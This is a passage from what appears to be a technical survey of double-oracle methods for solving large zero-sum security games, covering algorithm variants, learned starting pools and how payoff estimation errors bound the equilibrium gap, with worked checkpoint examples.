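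In tests with learned oracles, the method did well on larger games. On a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, the best mixture available in the final pool had an estimated average regret of 0.046, against 0.193 for the standard rule after the same amount of simulated play. On Kuhn poker, a three-card toy game, the standard rule was as good or slightly better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept the extra computation low by training one neural network for all the candidates. A user whose oracle solves an integer program cannot do this, and would need K oracle calls and K evaluations in every round.

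### Mixing at every decision point

Double oracle can take many iterations partly because it treats each whole plan as indivisible. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the attacker first chooses one of two tables, both players learn which one, and they then play rock-paper-scissors there. A defender plan specifies a move for each table, so there are nine plans. Double oracle, started from random plans, added all nine in 122 of the paper's 150 runs. With ten tables there would be 3^10 = 59,049 defender plans.

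Their remedy, extensive-form double oracle, lets the players mix separately at each decision point, defined by everything a player has seen and done so far. The restricted game allows, at each decision point, every move that some plan in the pool makes there. Three defender plans (rock at both tables, paper at both, scissors at both) then give the defender all nine combinations. Every round but the last must add a new move somewhere, so the number of rounds is at most the number of decision points, counting the final positions. An earlier method, sequence-form double oracle, adds sequences of moves instead. Zhang and Sandholm note that both methods finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game tree.

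The size of the game tree limits this method. In the bigger-number game, a player can have announced any of 2^j strings after j digits, so the tree has exponentially many decision points even though the game has only about 3b states. Splitting plans by decision point also doesn't help when a defender places all checkpoints at once, because the defender then has a single decision with billions of moves. The method suits patrols and pursuits in which players react to what they see, if the tree is moderate in size.

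The algorithm can also need a lot of computation even when it takes few rounds. Extensive-form double oracle solves its restricted games approximately and halves the tolerance each time it meets it. According to *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023), each halving quadruples the number of solver steps required, so ten halvings multiply it by about a million. In the worst case, the total number of steps is exponential in the number of decision points, although the number of rounds is only linear. The 2023 paper proposes calling the oracles at fixed intervals instead of waiting for an accurate solution. With an interval of 50 steps, this method was far ahead on a sequential version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields. A follow-up, *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), traces part of the remaining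 work to solving each restricted game from scratch.

### Versions that learn as they go

Online Double Oracle, the method of Dinh and colleagues, never solves a restricted game. After each step, each player updates the weights of the plans in its pool, as in Virtual Double Oracle, and uses the oracle to find a best response to the opponent's average play since the pool last changed. If that response is new, the player adds it to the pool and makes all the weights equal again.

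If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the players' average strategies after T steps form an ε-equilibrium with

ε = √(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T),

where k₁ and k₂ are the sizes of the two final pools. Writing k for the larger one, the error is O(√(k ln k / T)). T counts learning steps, and in the basic version each step includes a call to both oracles. With 50 plans in each pool, the formula needs about 3.9 million steps to guarantee an error of 0.01. That is out of the question for an oracle that takes even a second, though real runs may do much better than the bound.

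The formula doesn't contain n, but k can depend on n. Dinh and colleagues argue that k depends on the size of the equilibrium's support, not on the size of the game. Their evidence is a set of random matrices with a fixed number of columns, where the pool stopped growing as they added rows. They acknowledge that k can equal the size of the whole game in the worst case. This happens in the bigger-number game, where the support is one plan but the pool has to grow until it includes every number.

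Unlike the standard loop, the method guarantees no regret, meaning that a player's average result approaches that of the best fixed plan in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. A defender who plays the same game every day could use this to get more than the game's value against an attacker who plays badly, while an equilibrium strategy only guarantees the value.

Virtual Double Oracle doesn't reset the weights when a plan is added, so its guarantee has an insertion term for each addition instead of a restart term. The insertion term is the natural logarithm of the total weight after the addition divided by the total before. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the new plan takes half of the new total, and ln 100, or about 4.6, when it takes 99%.

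Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki prove that if these costs plus the logarithm of the initial pool size total at most ck for some constant c, the gap within the discovered plans is at most 2√(2ck/T) for payoffs between −1 and 1, which removes the ln k from the rate. In their measurements, the cost per plan never exceeded 1.03 on two small poker games, but on random matrices its maximum rose from 2.8 to 4.0 as the matrices grew from 25 to 250 plans per player. With c = 4, the new bound is tighter than the old one only when the pool has more than about 55 plans.

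The guarantee also doesn't cover plans that neither player has found yet. In the bigger-number game, the players can be in exact equilibrium within their pools and still each be 2 short of a best response. The rate therefore describes how fast the players learn to use their pools, but it doesn't limit how long it takes to find the missing plans.

The experiments compare all these methods with the standard loop after the same number of oracle responses, 200 per player. The figures are half the gap as a share of the largest payoff, with exact oracles:

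| Game | Online Double Oracle | Virtual Double Oracle | Discounted version | Standard double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc poker, eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Liar's Dice, five-sided dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

The standard loop did best on all four, and on the two remaining games its error was practically zero. Dinh and colleagues had found the opposite, but they solved double oracle's restricted games with slow weight updates and counted every update against it. The standard loop is the better choice when a linear program can solve the restricted games and the oracles take most of the time.

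The discounted version gives less weight to the past, because full historical weights can put almost all the weight on one plan. Its figures are biased in its favor, since Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki chose the discount for each game after seeing the results. Discounting matters more when the oracle makes mistakes. When the oracle's replies were randomly disturbed on Leduc poker, Virtual Double Oracle ended at 0.031, worse than Online Double Oracle's 0.022, while the discounted version reached 0.017.

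There is also a lower bound that holds whatever mixtures the loop chooses. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2024) studies methods that learn about A only by multiplying it by vectors. On some games, any deterministic method of this kind needs about ε^(−2/3) multiplications to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, and algorithms from 2026 match this. The bound also applies to double oracle, because two multiplications can reproduce a round, one to find both best responses and one to read off the new row and column. But it is low, at around 100 multiplications for an error of 0.001. The exponential cases lie far above it because an oracle returns a single plan, whereas a multiplication returns the payoffs of all of them. In a game with billions of plans, the multiplication is impractical.

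### Better starting pools

All of these bounds assume that the starting plans are chosen at random or by an adversary. If the pools for the bigger-number game contain the top number at the start, the first round confirms the equilibrium. A good start could save more than any change to the loop, but a careless one makes things worse, as random starting placements did for RUGGED.

CAP-DO uses earlier games with the same plans but different payoffs to learn which plans to put in its starting pools. Wang, Liu and colleagues' test games differ in the targets' values, the effectiveness and cost of inspections, and the extra damage from hitting certain targets together. The program first solves 100 training games with ordinary double oracle. It labels a plan useful for a game if an oracle added it or if it has positive probability in the final solution. It then trains one model per player to rank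 plans using features such as the total value of the inspected targets. For a new game, the models score every plan, and each player's 50 highest-scoring plans form that player's starting pool.

In the test on games with 4,060 plans per player, the learned start reached the 5% gap within three enlargements in 88.0% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the hand-written rule. Simpler ways of reusing old games did worse. Copying the useful plans of the most similar training game succeeded in 50.0% of cases, and taking the plans that had been useful most often succeeded in 48.7%. With ten enlargements allowed, the learned start succeeded every time and needed 4.2 oracle calls on average, compared with 6.7 for the hand-written rule. The minimum is two calls, because every run has to check both players at least once.

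The learned start's advantage grew with the size of the game. With 9,880 plans per player and three enlargements, the success rates were 90.7% for the learned start and 52.7% for the hand-written rule. The models use the new game's payoffs, not just a list of generally good plans. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the same models without the payoff features, runs on the 4,060-plan games needed about four more enlargements on average.

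Larger starting pools also reduce the number of enlargements. In games with 560 plans per player, starting with 10 predicted plans led to 1.9 enlargements on average, 50 plans led to 0.16 and 100 plans to 0.01. But 100 plans is 18% of the plans in that game, and a checkpoint game has too many plans to start with 18% of them.

For the games with 9,880 plans, the 100 training runs took about 2.9 seconds each, and building the features and fitting the models took another 13 seconds. Ranking the plans for each new game takes 0.12 seconds. If new games are as hard as the training games, the method can't save time overall until about the 110th new game, even if it removes all the remaining work. A defender who already has records of old runs needs only the 13 seconds of preparation, and could start saving time overall after about five games.

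The method also has to score every plan. At the measured speed, ranking the 10^10 ways to place four checkpoints on the largest southern Mumbai map would take about 17 hours, longer than RUGGED took to solve that game from an ordinary start. At that scale, the models would have to rank only a short list of candidates from a fast heuristic, which Wang, Liu and colleagues did not test.

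## How payoff errors change the equilibrium

The results so far assume that every payoff is exact. In practice the entries often come from a simulator or a simplified model, so the solver works on an estimated game with payoff matrix Â. An exact equilibrium strategy for Â can be a poor strategy in the true game A. How poor depends on the errors Δ(i,j) = Â(i,j) − A(i,j), and the simplest measure of these is the payoff error τ, the largest absolute value of Δ(i,j). Errors also affect how many rounds the double-oracle loop takes and when it stops, but we start with the easier case of a solver that can use all of Â.

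### Sampling noise and modelling error

In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey the practice of building games from simulations. They point out that such a game can differ from the real situation both because its payoffs come from a limited number of noisy simulation runs and because the simulator is only a model.

Sampling noise is the difference between the average payoff over the runs made and the simulator's long-run average. Modelling error is the difference between that long-run average and the payoff in the real contest. Suppose a simulator assumes that a guard at a target worth 10 stops 90% of attacks, while real guards stop 70%. The simulator's average for a strike on the covered target settles at 1, but the true payoff is 3, and more runs will not reduce that difference.

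If the noise is at most 0.1 on every entry and the modelling error is at most 2, then τ is at most 2.1. Cutting the noise to 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many runs and lowers the bound only to 2.01. A user with a crude simulator can therefore lower the bound more by improving the simulator than by adding runs.

### How far the value and the gap can move

The bounds in terms of τ hold for both kinds of error. For any defender mixture p and attacker plan j, the expected payoff computed from Â differs from the true one by Σ_i p(i) Δ(i,j). This is a weighted average of errors, so it lies between −τ and τ. Since each attacker plan's payoff against p changes by at most τ, the maximum of these payoffs also changes by at most τ. Therefore |Û(p) − U(p)| ≤ τ for every p, and by the same reasoning |L̂(q) − L(q)| ≤ τ for every q, where Û(p) and L̂(q) are the upper and lower bounds computed from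 Â.

Let v be the value of A and v̂ the value of Â. If p is a minimax strategy of A, then Û(p) ≤ U(p) + τ = v + τ. Since v̂ is the smallest Û over all mixtures, v̂ ≤ v + τ. The same argument with the matrices swapped gives v ≤ v̂ + τ, so the two values differ by at most τ.

Now let (p̂, q̂) be an exact equilibrium of Â. Then Û(p̂) = L̂(q̂) = v̂, which gives

- U(p̂) ≤ v̂ + τ,
- L(q̂) ≥ v̂ − τ.

Subtracting gives a gap of at most 2τ for (p̂, q̂) in A. The defender's loss above the true value is part of this gap, so it is also at most 2τ. A defender who knows τ can plan for a worst-case loss of v̂ + τ without knowing v. If the solver leaves a gap of ε_solve in the estimated game, the bound on the gap in A becomes 2τ + ε_solve.

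Both limits are attained in a very small game. Suppose the attacker has one plan and the defender has two, which concede 2τ and 0, and the estimate for each is τ. The estimates tie, so the solver may return the plan that concedes 2τ. The estimated value is then τ while the true value is 0, and the gap is 2τ. The gap can be nearly as large without a tie. If the worse plan concedes 1.99τ and its estimate is 0.99τ, the solver must choose it over the plan that concedes 0, whose estimate is τ.

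*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of the 2τ bound for games with any number of players, where the payoffs need not sum to zero. Its lemma limits each player's regret to 2τ, because the player's best alternative may be worth τ more than its estimate and the player's equilibrium payoff may be worth τ less. In a zero-sum game, adding the two players' limits would only bound the gap by 4τ. The gap is in fact at most 2τ, because an error that makes the equilibrium payoff look too high for the attacker makes it look too low for the defender by the same amount, and these errors cancel when the regrets are added.

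Wang, Liu and colleagues prove a more general bound in their work on CAP-DO, which reuses solutions of earlier games. If two zero-sum games differ by at most δ in every entry, the gap of any fixed pair of strategies changes by at most 2δ from one game to the other. A pair with a gap of 0.1 in last month's game therefore has a gap of at most 0.5 this month if no payoff has moved by more than 0.2.

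### When the strategies jump

No such bound holds for the strategies themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, gives an example with four plans per player. In the notation used here the attacker's payoffs are:

| | attacker 1 | attacker 2 | attacker 3 | attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defender 1 | 0 | −t | 1 | −2 |
| defender 2 | t | 0 | −2 | 1 |
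| defender 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| defender 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so its value is 0 for every t. When t is positive, each player has exactly one optimal strategy, which plays plans 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities proportional to 2, 1, t and 0. When t is negative, swapping the names of plans 1 and 2, and of plans 3 and 4, gives the positive case, so the probabilities are proportional to 1, 2, 0 and |t|. At t = 0, a strategy is optimal if it puts any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 on plan 1 and the rest on plan 2.

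Suppose that t is really −0.01 but is estimated as +0.01. The defender should play plan 1 about a third of the time and plan 2 about two-thirds, but the solver swaps these probabilities. This small error moves about a third of the probability from plan 2 to plan 1, but the defender's worst case is only about 0.013 above the value of the game.

Two planners who simulate the same contest separately may therefore get very different schedules that are both good. Comparing worst-case losses shows whether a schedule from an estimated game is good. The distance between its probabilities and those of the true equilibrium is a poor guide.

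Other changes are gradual. A linear program's solution keeps the same support as long as the probabilities recomputed for that support stay non-negative and no plan outside it becomes worth adding. *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback* (2026) uses these conditions to work out how much error leaves a support unchanged. In the game with targets worth 10, 6, 3 and 2, the defender covers targets 1 and 2 and the value is 3.75. If the estimate for target 3 is below 3.75, the solution doesn't change. If the estimate for target 2 is 5 instead of 6, the support stays the same, but the defender covers target 2 with probability 1/3 instead of 0.375 and concedes 4. Once the estimate for target 2 falls below 30/7, or about 4.29, target 3 enters the support.

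Noise can also determine which plans are in the support when the true payoffs favor none of them. If each player has 50 plans and every true payoff is the same, any strategy is optimal. Suppose the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, so that Â is a random matrix of the kind Zhou studies. Equilibria of large random games use about half of each player's plans, and Zhou proves that the value has a standard deviation of about πσ/2n, where n is the number of plans per player. With 50 plans, the solver would return a mixture of about 25, chosen entirely by the noise, but the estimated value would typically be wrong by only about 0.03σ. The largest of the 2,500 payoff errors would be around 3.7σ, over a hundred times as big.

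Independent errors change the value little here because both players average over many of them, and because the effect of one player picking favourable errors offsets the effect of the other doing the same. With only one attacker plan, the solver would choose the lowest of 50 estimates, which on average is about 2.2σ too low. Modelling errors that all point in the same direction don't average out.

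In a zero-sum game, small payoff errors change the value only slightly, because choices that are nearly equal for the attacker are nearly equal for the defender too. This need not hold in other games. Suppose two targets are worth 5.00 and 5.01 to the attacker, while the defender would lose 1 at one and 100 at the other. An error of 0.02 in the attacker's payoffs can reverse the attacker's choice and change the defender's loss by 99. Payoffs can also jump at equilibrium. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) describes two general-sum games with slightly different payoffs, each with a single equilibrium of a looser kind than Nash's. The equilibrium is in the top left corner of the payoff table in one game and in the bottom right corner in the other.

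### Finding every equilibrium

Small errors can create or remove equilibria. At t = 0 in Zhou's game, playing plans 1 and 2 with equal probability is an equilibrium, but at t = 0.01 it is not, because either player can gain 0.005 by switching to plan 1. Someone who computes only the exact equilibria of an estimated game can therefore miss equilibria of the true game.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, show how far the search has to widen. Their theorem covers any number of players and has two parts:

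- every exact equilibrium of A is a 2τ-equilibrium of Â,
- every 2τ-equilibrium of Â is a 4τ-equilibrium of A.

The proof uses the fact that a player's regret differs by at most 2τ between the two games. A player with no regret in A therefore has regret at most 2τ in Â, and a player with regret at most 2τ in Â has regret at most 4τ in A. So a search for all the 2τ-equilibria of Â finds every equilibrium of A, and everything it finds is a 4τ-equilibrium of A. In a zero-sum game, the same proof works with the gap in place of the regret.

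A defender in a zero-sum game needs only one equilibrium, and any exact equilibrium of Â has a gap of at most 2τ. The wider search is useful to a defender who wants to choose between equilibria, perhaps because one schedule requires moving fewer checkpoints each day, but it raises the bound on the gap from 2τ to 4τ.

### Two errors in the four-target game

Suppose the estimate for target 3 is 4.5 instead of 3. The three entries for a strike on target 3 when it has no guard are all 1.5 too high, so τ = 1.5 and the bound on the gap is 3. With estimated values of 10, 6 and 4.5, target 3 is now tempting enough to need a guard, and the coverage rule gives

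(1 − x/10) + (1 − x/6) + (1 − x/4.5) = 1, so x = 4.09.

The defender covers targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.591, 0.318 and 0.091. In the true game, a strike on target 1 or 2 earns the attacker 4.09, and a strike on target 3 earns only 2.73. The defender's worst-case loss is 4.09 instead of 3.75 because the defender wastes a little coverage on target 3.

In the estimated equilibrium, the attacker strikes targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.205, 0.341 and 0.455. The defender's best response is to cover target 1 or target 2, which limits the attacker's payoff to 3.41. The true gap is 4.09 − 3.41 = 0.68, less than a quarter of the bound.

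Now suppose that the estimate for target 3 is correct and the estimate for target 2 is 3 instead of 6. Then τ = 3 and the bound is 6. The estimated values are 10, 3, 3 and 2, the coverage rule gives x = 2.61, and the defender covers target 1 with probability 0.739 and targets 2 and 3 with probability 0.130 each. In the true game, a strike on target 2 earns 6 × 0.870 = 5.22, so the defender expects to lose at most 2.61 but can lose twice that. The attacker's mixture guarantees 2.61 in the true game, so the gap is 5.22 − 2.61 = 2.61.

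An error of the same size in the other direction would have done less harm. If the estimate for target 2 were 9, the defender would cover targets 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.526 and 0.474 and concede 4.74. An overestimate makes the defender put guards where they are less useful, while an underestimate leaves a valuable target nearly unguarded.

The defender loses 0.34 if the estimate for target 3 is 1.5 too high but nothing if it is 1.5 too low, because the true equilibrium already leaves target 3 uncovered. All four cases satisfy the 2τ bound, which does not distinguish between them.

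### Weighting the errors and keeping their signs

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, derive bounds that account for how much the equilibrium uses each payoff entry. They study games in which estimating each payoff takes many runs of a network simulator, so they simulate only some of the entries and predict the rest with a learned model. They deliberately leave large errors in entries that the equilibrium hardly uses. Those entries determine τ, the largest error in the matrix, so the 2τ bound is nearly useless for their purpose.

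Their argument follows one player's regret through the two matrices. Take the attacker, and write p̂Δq̂ for the average error at the estimated equilibrium, Σ_i Σ_j p̂(i) Δ(i,j) q̂(j). Against p̂, attacker plan j truly earns

Σ_i p̂(i) A(i,j) = Σ_i p̂(i) Â(i,j) − Σ_i p̂(i) Δ(i,j).

The first sum on the right is at most v̂, because (p̂, q̂) is an equilibrium of Â. The attacker's true payoff at (p̂, q̂) is v̂ − p̂Δq̂. Subtracting this from the payoff of the best plan gives

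attacker's regret ≤ max_j [−Σ_i p̂(i) Δ(i,j)] + p̂Δq̂.

The first term is large if Â understates what some alternative plan would earn, and the second is large if Â overstates what the attacker earns at the equilibrium. Errors in the opposite directions make the bound smaller.

The same steps for the defender, who wants low payoffs, give

defender's regret ≤ max_i [Σ_j Δ(i,j) q̂(j)] − p̂Δq̂.

The danger here is that Â overstates the loss of an alternative plan while understating the equilibrium loss.

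Lanier and colleagues treat general-sum games, where each player has a separate payoff matrix with separate errors, so they take the larger of the two regrets. In a zero-sum game both players share Δ. The term p̂Δq̂ appears with opposite signs in the two regrets and cancels when they are added:

gap ≤ max_i [Σ_j Δ(i,j) q̂(j)] + max_j [−Σ_i p̂(i) Δ(i,j)].

In a zero-sum game, therefore, only errors in the payoffs of alternative strategies affect the gap. Overstating the equilibrium payoff moves regret from one player to the other but leaves their total regret unchanged. If the solver is inexact, ε_solve is added to the right-hand side of the bound.

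Replacing every Δ(i,j) with its absolute value loosens the bound on the gap to the largest average absolute error in any row, weighted by q̂, plus the largest in any column, weighted by p̂. Each of these averages is at most τ, which gives the 2τ bound again. Lanier and colleagues give a corresponding chain of four bounds for a single player's regret in a general-sum game. The bound gets looser at each step, first by removing the signs, then by replacing the two terms with twice the larger one, and finally by ignoring the weights.

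For the errors worked out above, the bounds on the gap are:

| Error | 2τ | Weighted, without signs | Weighted, with signs | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 3 estimated at 4.5 | 3 | 2.05 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Target 2 estimated at 3 | 6 | 3.91 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| Target 3 estimated at 1.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

The signed bound is exact in the first two rows because the errors lie at targets that the estimated equilibrium uses. Against p̂, a strike on such a target earns exactly v̂ in the estimated game, so any understatement of its payoff becomes regret. In the last row, Â understates strike 3 by 1.5. Correcting the error raises that strike's payoff from 1.5 to 3, which is below the estimated value of 3.75, so the strike is still not worth choosing. The bound is loose here because it ignores the gap between the strike's estimated payoff and v̂.

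Accounting for the signs of the errors can tighten the bounds. If every estimate is too high by 1, the bounds without signs allow a gap of 2, but the bounds with signs limit it to 1 − 1 = 0. Zero is correct because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change anyone's best choice.

The weights also determine which entries can be wrong without affecting either player's regret. Errors in a column that q̂ never plays do not enter the defender's regret, and errors in a row that p̂ never plays do not enter the attacker's. An entry can therefore matter only if its row or column is in the support. In the four-target game, where both supports are plans 1 and 2, four of the 16 entries are harmless: those where the defender covers target 3 or 4 and the attacker strikes target 3 or 4. This share grows quickly as the pools become larger relative to the supports. These entries are harmless for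 the equilibrium the solver returned, but with different errors it might have returned another, so we cannot identify them before solving Â.

Lanier and colleagues measured how tight the bounds were in 240 runs on three general-sum games with 21 plans per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, simulating between 5% and 70% of the entries. The signed bound, including the solver's gap, was on average a quarter of 2τ. Keeping both terms without signs gave 0.33 of 2τ on average, and doubling the weighted error gave 0.47. In the median run, the signed bound was 2.3 times the true value of the larger regret, compared with 11.4 times for 2τ. The solver's gap was needed because without it the signed bound fell slightly below the true regret in three runs of a Colonel Blotto game.

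These ratios somewhat overstate the advantage of the new bounds. The method that produced the estimates makes its largest errors in entries that aren't played at equilibrium, which is where weighting helps most. If someone simulated every entry equally often, the errors would be more even and the improvement probably smaller. The bounds also contain Δ, which a user with only estimates doesn't know, so in this form they can explain after the fact why a solution is good or bad but can't certify one in advance.

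### RANGER and the checkpoint counted twice

Lanier and colleagues note that their bound doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so it also covers a misspecified model, though they don't study that case. The checkpoint game provides a well-documented example of such a model. *Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010) introduced RANGER, the method that adds up coverage probabilities along a path. Instead of listing checkpoint placements, RANGER solves a small linear program for the probability of a checkpoint on each road. Tsai and colleagues then convert these probabilities into placements and prove that the conversion is correct under certain assumptions.

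The sum of the coverage probabilities is the expected number of checkpoints on the path, so RANGER in effect solves a game with a different payoff matrix. If a placement puts n checkpoints on a path to a target worth T, the attacker's estimated payoff is T(1 − n), while the true payoff is T if n is 0 and 0 otherwise. The two agree when n is 0 or 1, but when n is 2 the estimate is −T instead of 0, because it counts the same capture twice. Every error understates the attacker's payoff, and errors in that direction harm the defender.

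Jain and colleagues show the effect on the three-node network described earlier, in which three parallel roads lead to target 1 and a single road leads on to target 2. Here the targets are worth 1 and 2, and the defender has two checkpoints. Let a be the coverage of each parallel road and b the coverage of the onward road. RANGER makes the two targets equally attractive and uses up both checkpoints:

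- 1 − a = 2(1 − a − b),
- 3a + b = 2.

The solution is a = 3/5 and b = 1/5, and the attacker's estimated payoff is 2/5 at either target.

No placement of the checkpoints achieves this. Whenever one checkpoint is on the onward road, the other is on a parallel road, and an attacker who takes both roads meets two checkpoints, one of which is redundant. Suppose the defender always pairs the onward road with the same parallel road. An attacker who takes these two roads gets through with probability 2/5 and gains 4/5, twice the estimate.

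Jain and colleagues give 4/5 as the least the attacker can gain against RANGER's probabilities, but this is the attacker's gain under the pairing of checkpoints that is worst for the defender. If the defender pairs the onward road equally often with each of the three parallel roads, an attacker heading for target 2 gets through only when the checkpoints are on the two parallel roads the attacker isn't using. This happens with probability 4/15, so the attacker gains 8/15, or about 0.53. Every pairing gives the attacker at least this much.

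The best strategy blocks two of the parallel roads two-thirds of the time, and the onward road plus one parallel road the rest of the time, choosing the parallel roads at random. An attacker then reaches target 1 with probability 4/9 or target 2 with probability 2/9, for an expected gain of 4/9 either way. RANGER covers the onward road only one time in five instead of one time in three, because it counts some attackers as caught twice and so overstates how well target 2 is protected.

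The signed bound limits the defender's worst-case loss to v̂ plus the largest expected amount by which the matrix understates any attacker plan's payoff against p̂. With the even pairing, each path to target 2 meets two checkpoints with probability 1/15, and the matrix understates the attacker's payoff by 2 whenever that happens. The bound is therefore 2/5 + 2/15 = 8/15, which is exactly what the attacker gets.

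### Why the error has no limit

Now let target 2 be worth H, where H > 1. The same two equations, with H in place of 2, give a = (H + 1)/(2H + 1) and b = (H − 1)/(2H + 1). The attacker's estimated payoff is H/(2H + 1), which is always below 1/2.

An attacker can pick one of the parallel roads at random and continue to target 2. The onward road is open with probability 1 − b = (H + 2)/(2H + 1), which is more than 1/2. Even then the defender can block at most two of the three parallel roads, so the attacker gets past them with probability at least 1/3. The attacker's expected gain is therefore at least

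H(H + 2) / (3(2H + 1)) > H/6.

The defender could hold the attacker to 2/3 by always blocking the onward road and one parallel road chosen at random. Any strategy consistent with RANGER's probabilities is therefore more than H/4 times as bad as this one, and H can be as large as we like.

With H = 100, the estimated loss is about 0.5, the real loss is at least 16.9, and the alternative strategy would lose at most 0.67. If payoffs are rescaled so that target 2 is worth 1, the real loss stays above 1/6 as H grows, while the optimal loss falls towards zero. This is consistent with the 2τ bound, since the payoff of a path with two checkpoints is wrong by H.

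### Errors on larger networks

An example built to defeat a method doesn't show how often the method fails. Jain and colleagues therefore compared RANGER with their exact algorithm on three kinds of network, with two checkpoints and three targets, over 30 trials for each size. Target values were random and averaged 500. The error is the defender's extra loss when the attacker responds optimally to RANGER's strategy:

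| Network | Intersections | Trials with a suboptimal solution | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Mumbai | 45 | 90% | 215 | 721 |
| Southern Mumbai | 129 | 100% | 250 | 489 |
| Braid | 10 | 30% | 210 | 472 |
| Braid | 20 | 37% | 259 | 599 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 100% | 191 | 273 |
| Fully connected | 20 | 100% | 80 | 117 |

A braid is a chain of intersections in which two or three parallel roads join each one to the next, as in the example above. The average errors must cover only the trials in which RANGER was wrong. If the average of 210 on the smaller braids included the 70% of trials with no error, the errors in the other 30% would average 700, which is more than the largest error.

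On the city maps RANGER was almost always wrong, and the average error was more than 40% of the average target value. Jain and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable for deployment. The results depend partly on how they turned road probabilities into placements, because it matters which checkpoints are paired, as the three-node example shows. The tests also used only two checkpoints, so a path could never meet more than one redundant checkpoint.

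In sufficiently general games, the computed coverage probabilities may not correspond to any mixed strategy, a more basic failure that Letchford and Conitzer note in *Solving Security Games on Graphs via Marginal Probabilities*. In the three-node example, the probabilities do correspond to a mixed strategy, and only the payoffs are wrong. Adding up coverage is exact if no placement puts two checkpoints on the same path, or if a second encounter penalizes the attacker as much as the first, as in the supply-run games where penalties add up.

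RANGER's linear program has no sampling noise, and solving it more accurately would not change the strategy, which is already optimal for the program's payoffs. Those payoffs are wrong, and Jain and colleagues could measure the resulting error only by giving the strategy to an attacker's oracle that used the true payoffs.

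## How payoff errors change the course of the loop

When a solver has the whole estimated game, payoff errors change only the mixtures it returns. A double-oracle program uses only the entries for plans in its pools, and its oracles choose those plans. Wellman and colleagues point out that an estimated game usually covers only some of the possible plans. In a double-oracle loop, payoff errors also affect which plans are covered. An error can add a useless plan to a pool, keep a useful one out, or stop the loop too early or too late.

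The effect of payoff errors depends on where the oracles get their payoffs. They may use the same stored estimates as the linear program, search the true game while the linear program uses estimates, or run new simulations every time.

### Oracles that use the stored estimates

Suppose the program uses the same estimate of each payoff in the linear program and in both oracles. It can do this without storing the whole matrix if the simulator's random seed depends only on the pair of plans, because the same pair then always gives the same estimate.

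The program is then solving Â, a game with fixed payoffs, so all the earlier results about the loop apply to it. The loop ends, the bounds enclose the value of Â, and a measured gap of zero means an exact equilibrium of Â. But the measured gap does not show how far Â is from A. If the loop stops at tolerance ε, the true gap can be as large as ε + 2τ, where τ is the largest error in any entry the oracles could use, including entries for plans that never enter a pool.

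Two hand-worked runs on the four-target game show how differently errors can affect the loop. The targets' true values are 10, 6, 3 and 2, and both pools start with only the plan for target 4. With exact payoffs, the loop takes five rounds.

In the first run, the estimate for target 3 is 4.5 instead of 3. The first four rounds are the same as with exact payoffs, because strike 3 never looks like the attacker's best response. The run then continues as follows:

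| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | p | q | L̂(q) | Û(p) | New plan | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 | cover 1: 0.625, cover 2: 0.375 | strike 1: 0.375, strike 2: 0.625 | 3.75 | 4.5 | strike 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | cover 1: 0.55 or more, cover 2: 0.25 or more | strike 3 | 0 | 4.5 | cover 3 | 3.75 to 4.5 |
| 7 | all | all | cover 1: 0.591, cover 2: 0.318, cover 3: 0.091 | strike 1: 0.205, strike 2: 0.341, strike 3: 0.455 | 4.09 | 4.09 | none | 0.68 |

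In round 5 the program has the equilibrium of the true game, but it abandons that equilibrium because strike 3 appears to earn 4.5. It stops two rounds later with a worse strategy. By then both pools contain every plan, so the program has used all 16 entries of the matrix, as many as it would need to solve the full game directly.

A counting argument by Wang, Liu and colleagues explains the extra rounds. It limits the number of enlargements in a run by comparing that run with a reference run. The limit is the number of plans added by the reference run that are missing from the starting pools, plus the number of plans added by the run that the reference run never needed. Their result is for different starting pools in the same game, but the argument only requires every enlargement to add at least one new plan, so it also applies here. The correct run adds four plans (strikes 1 and 2, covers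 1 and 2). The error adds strike 3 and cover 3, which makes six enlargements and seven rounds.

In the second run, the estimate for target 3 is correct, but the estimate for target 2 is 1.5 instead of 6. The first two rounds are again the same as with exact payoffs. From round 3 the run goes as follows:

| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | p | q | L̂(q) | Û(p) | New plan | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
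| 3 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | cover 1: 5/6, cover 4: 1/6 | strike 1: 1/6, strike 4: 5/6 | 1.67 | 3 | strike 3 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4, 1 | 4, 1, 3 | cover 1: 0.7 or more, cover 4: the rest | strike 3 | 0 | 3 | cover 3 | 6 |
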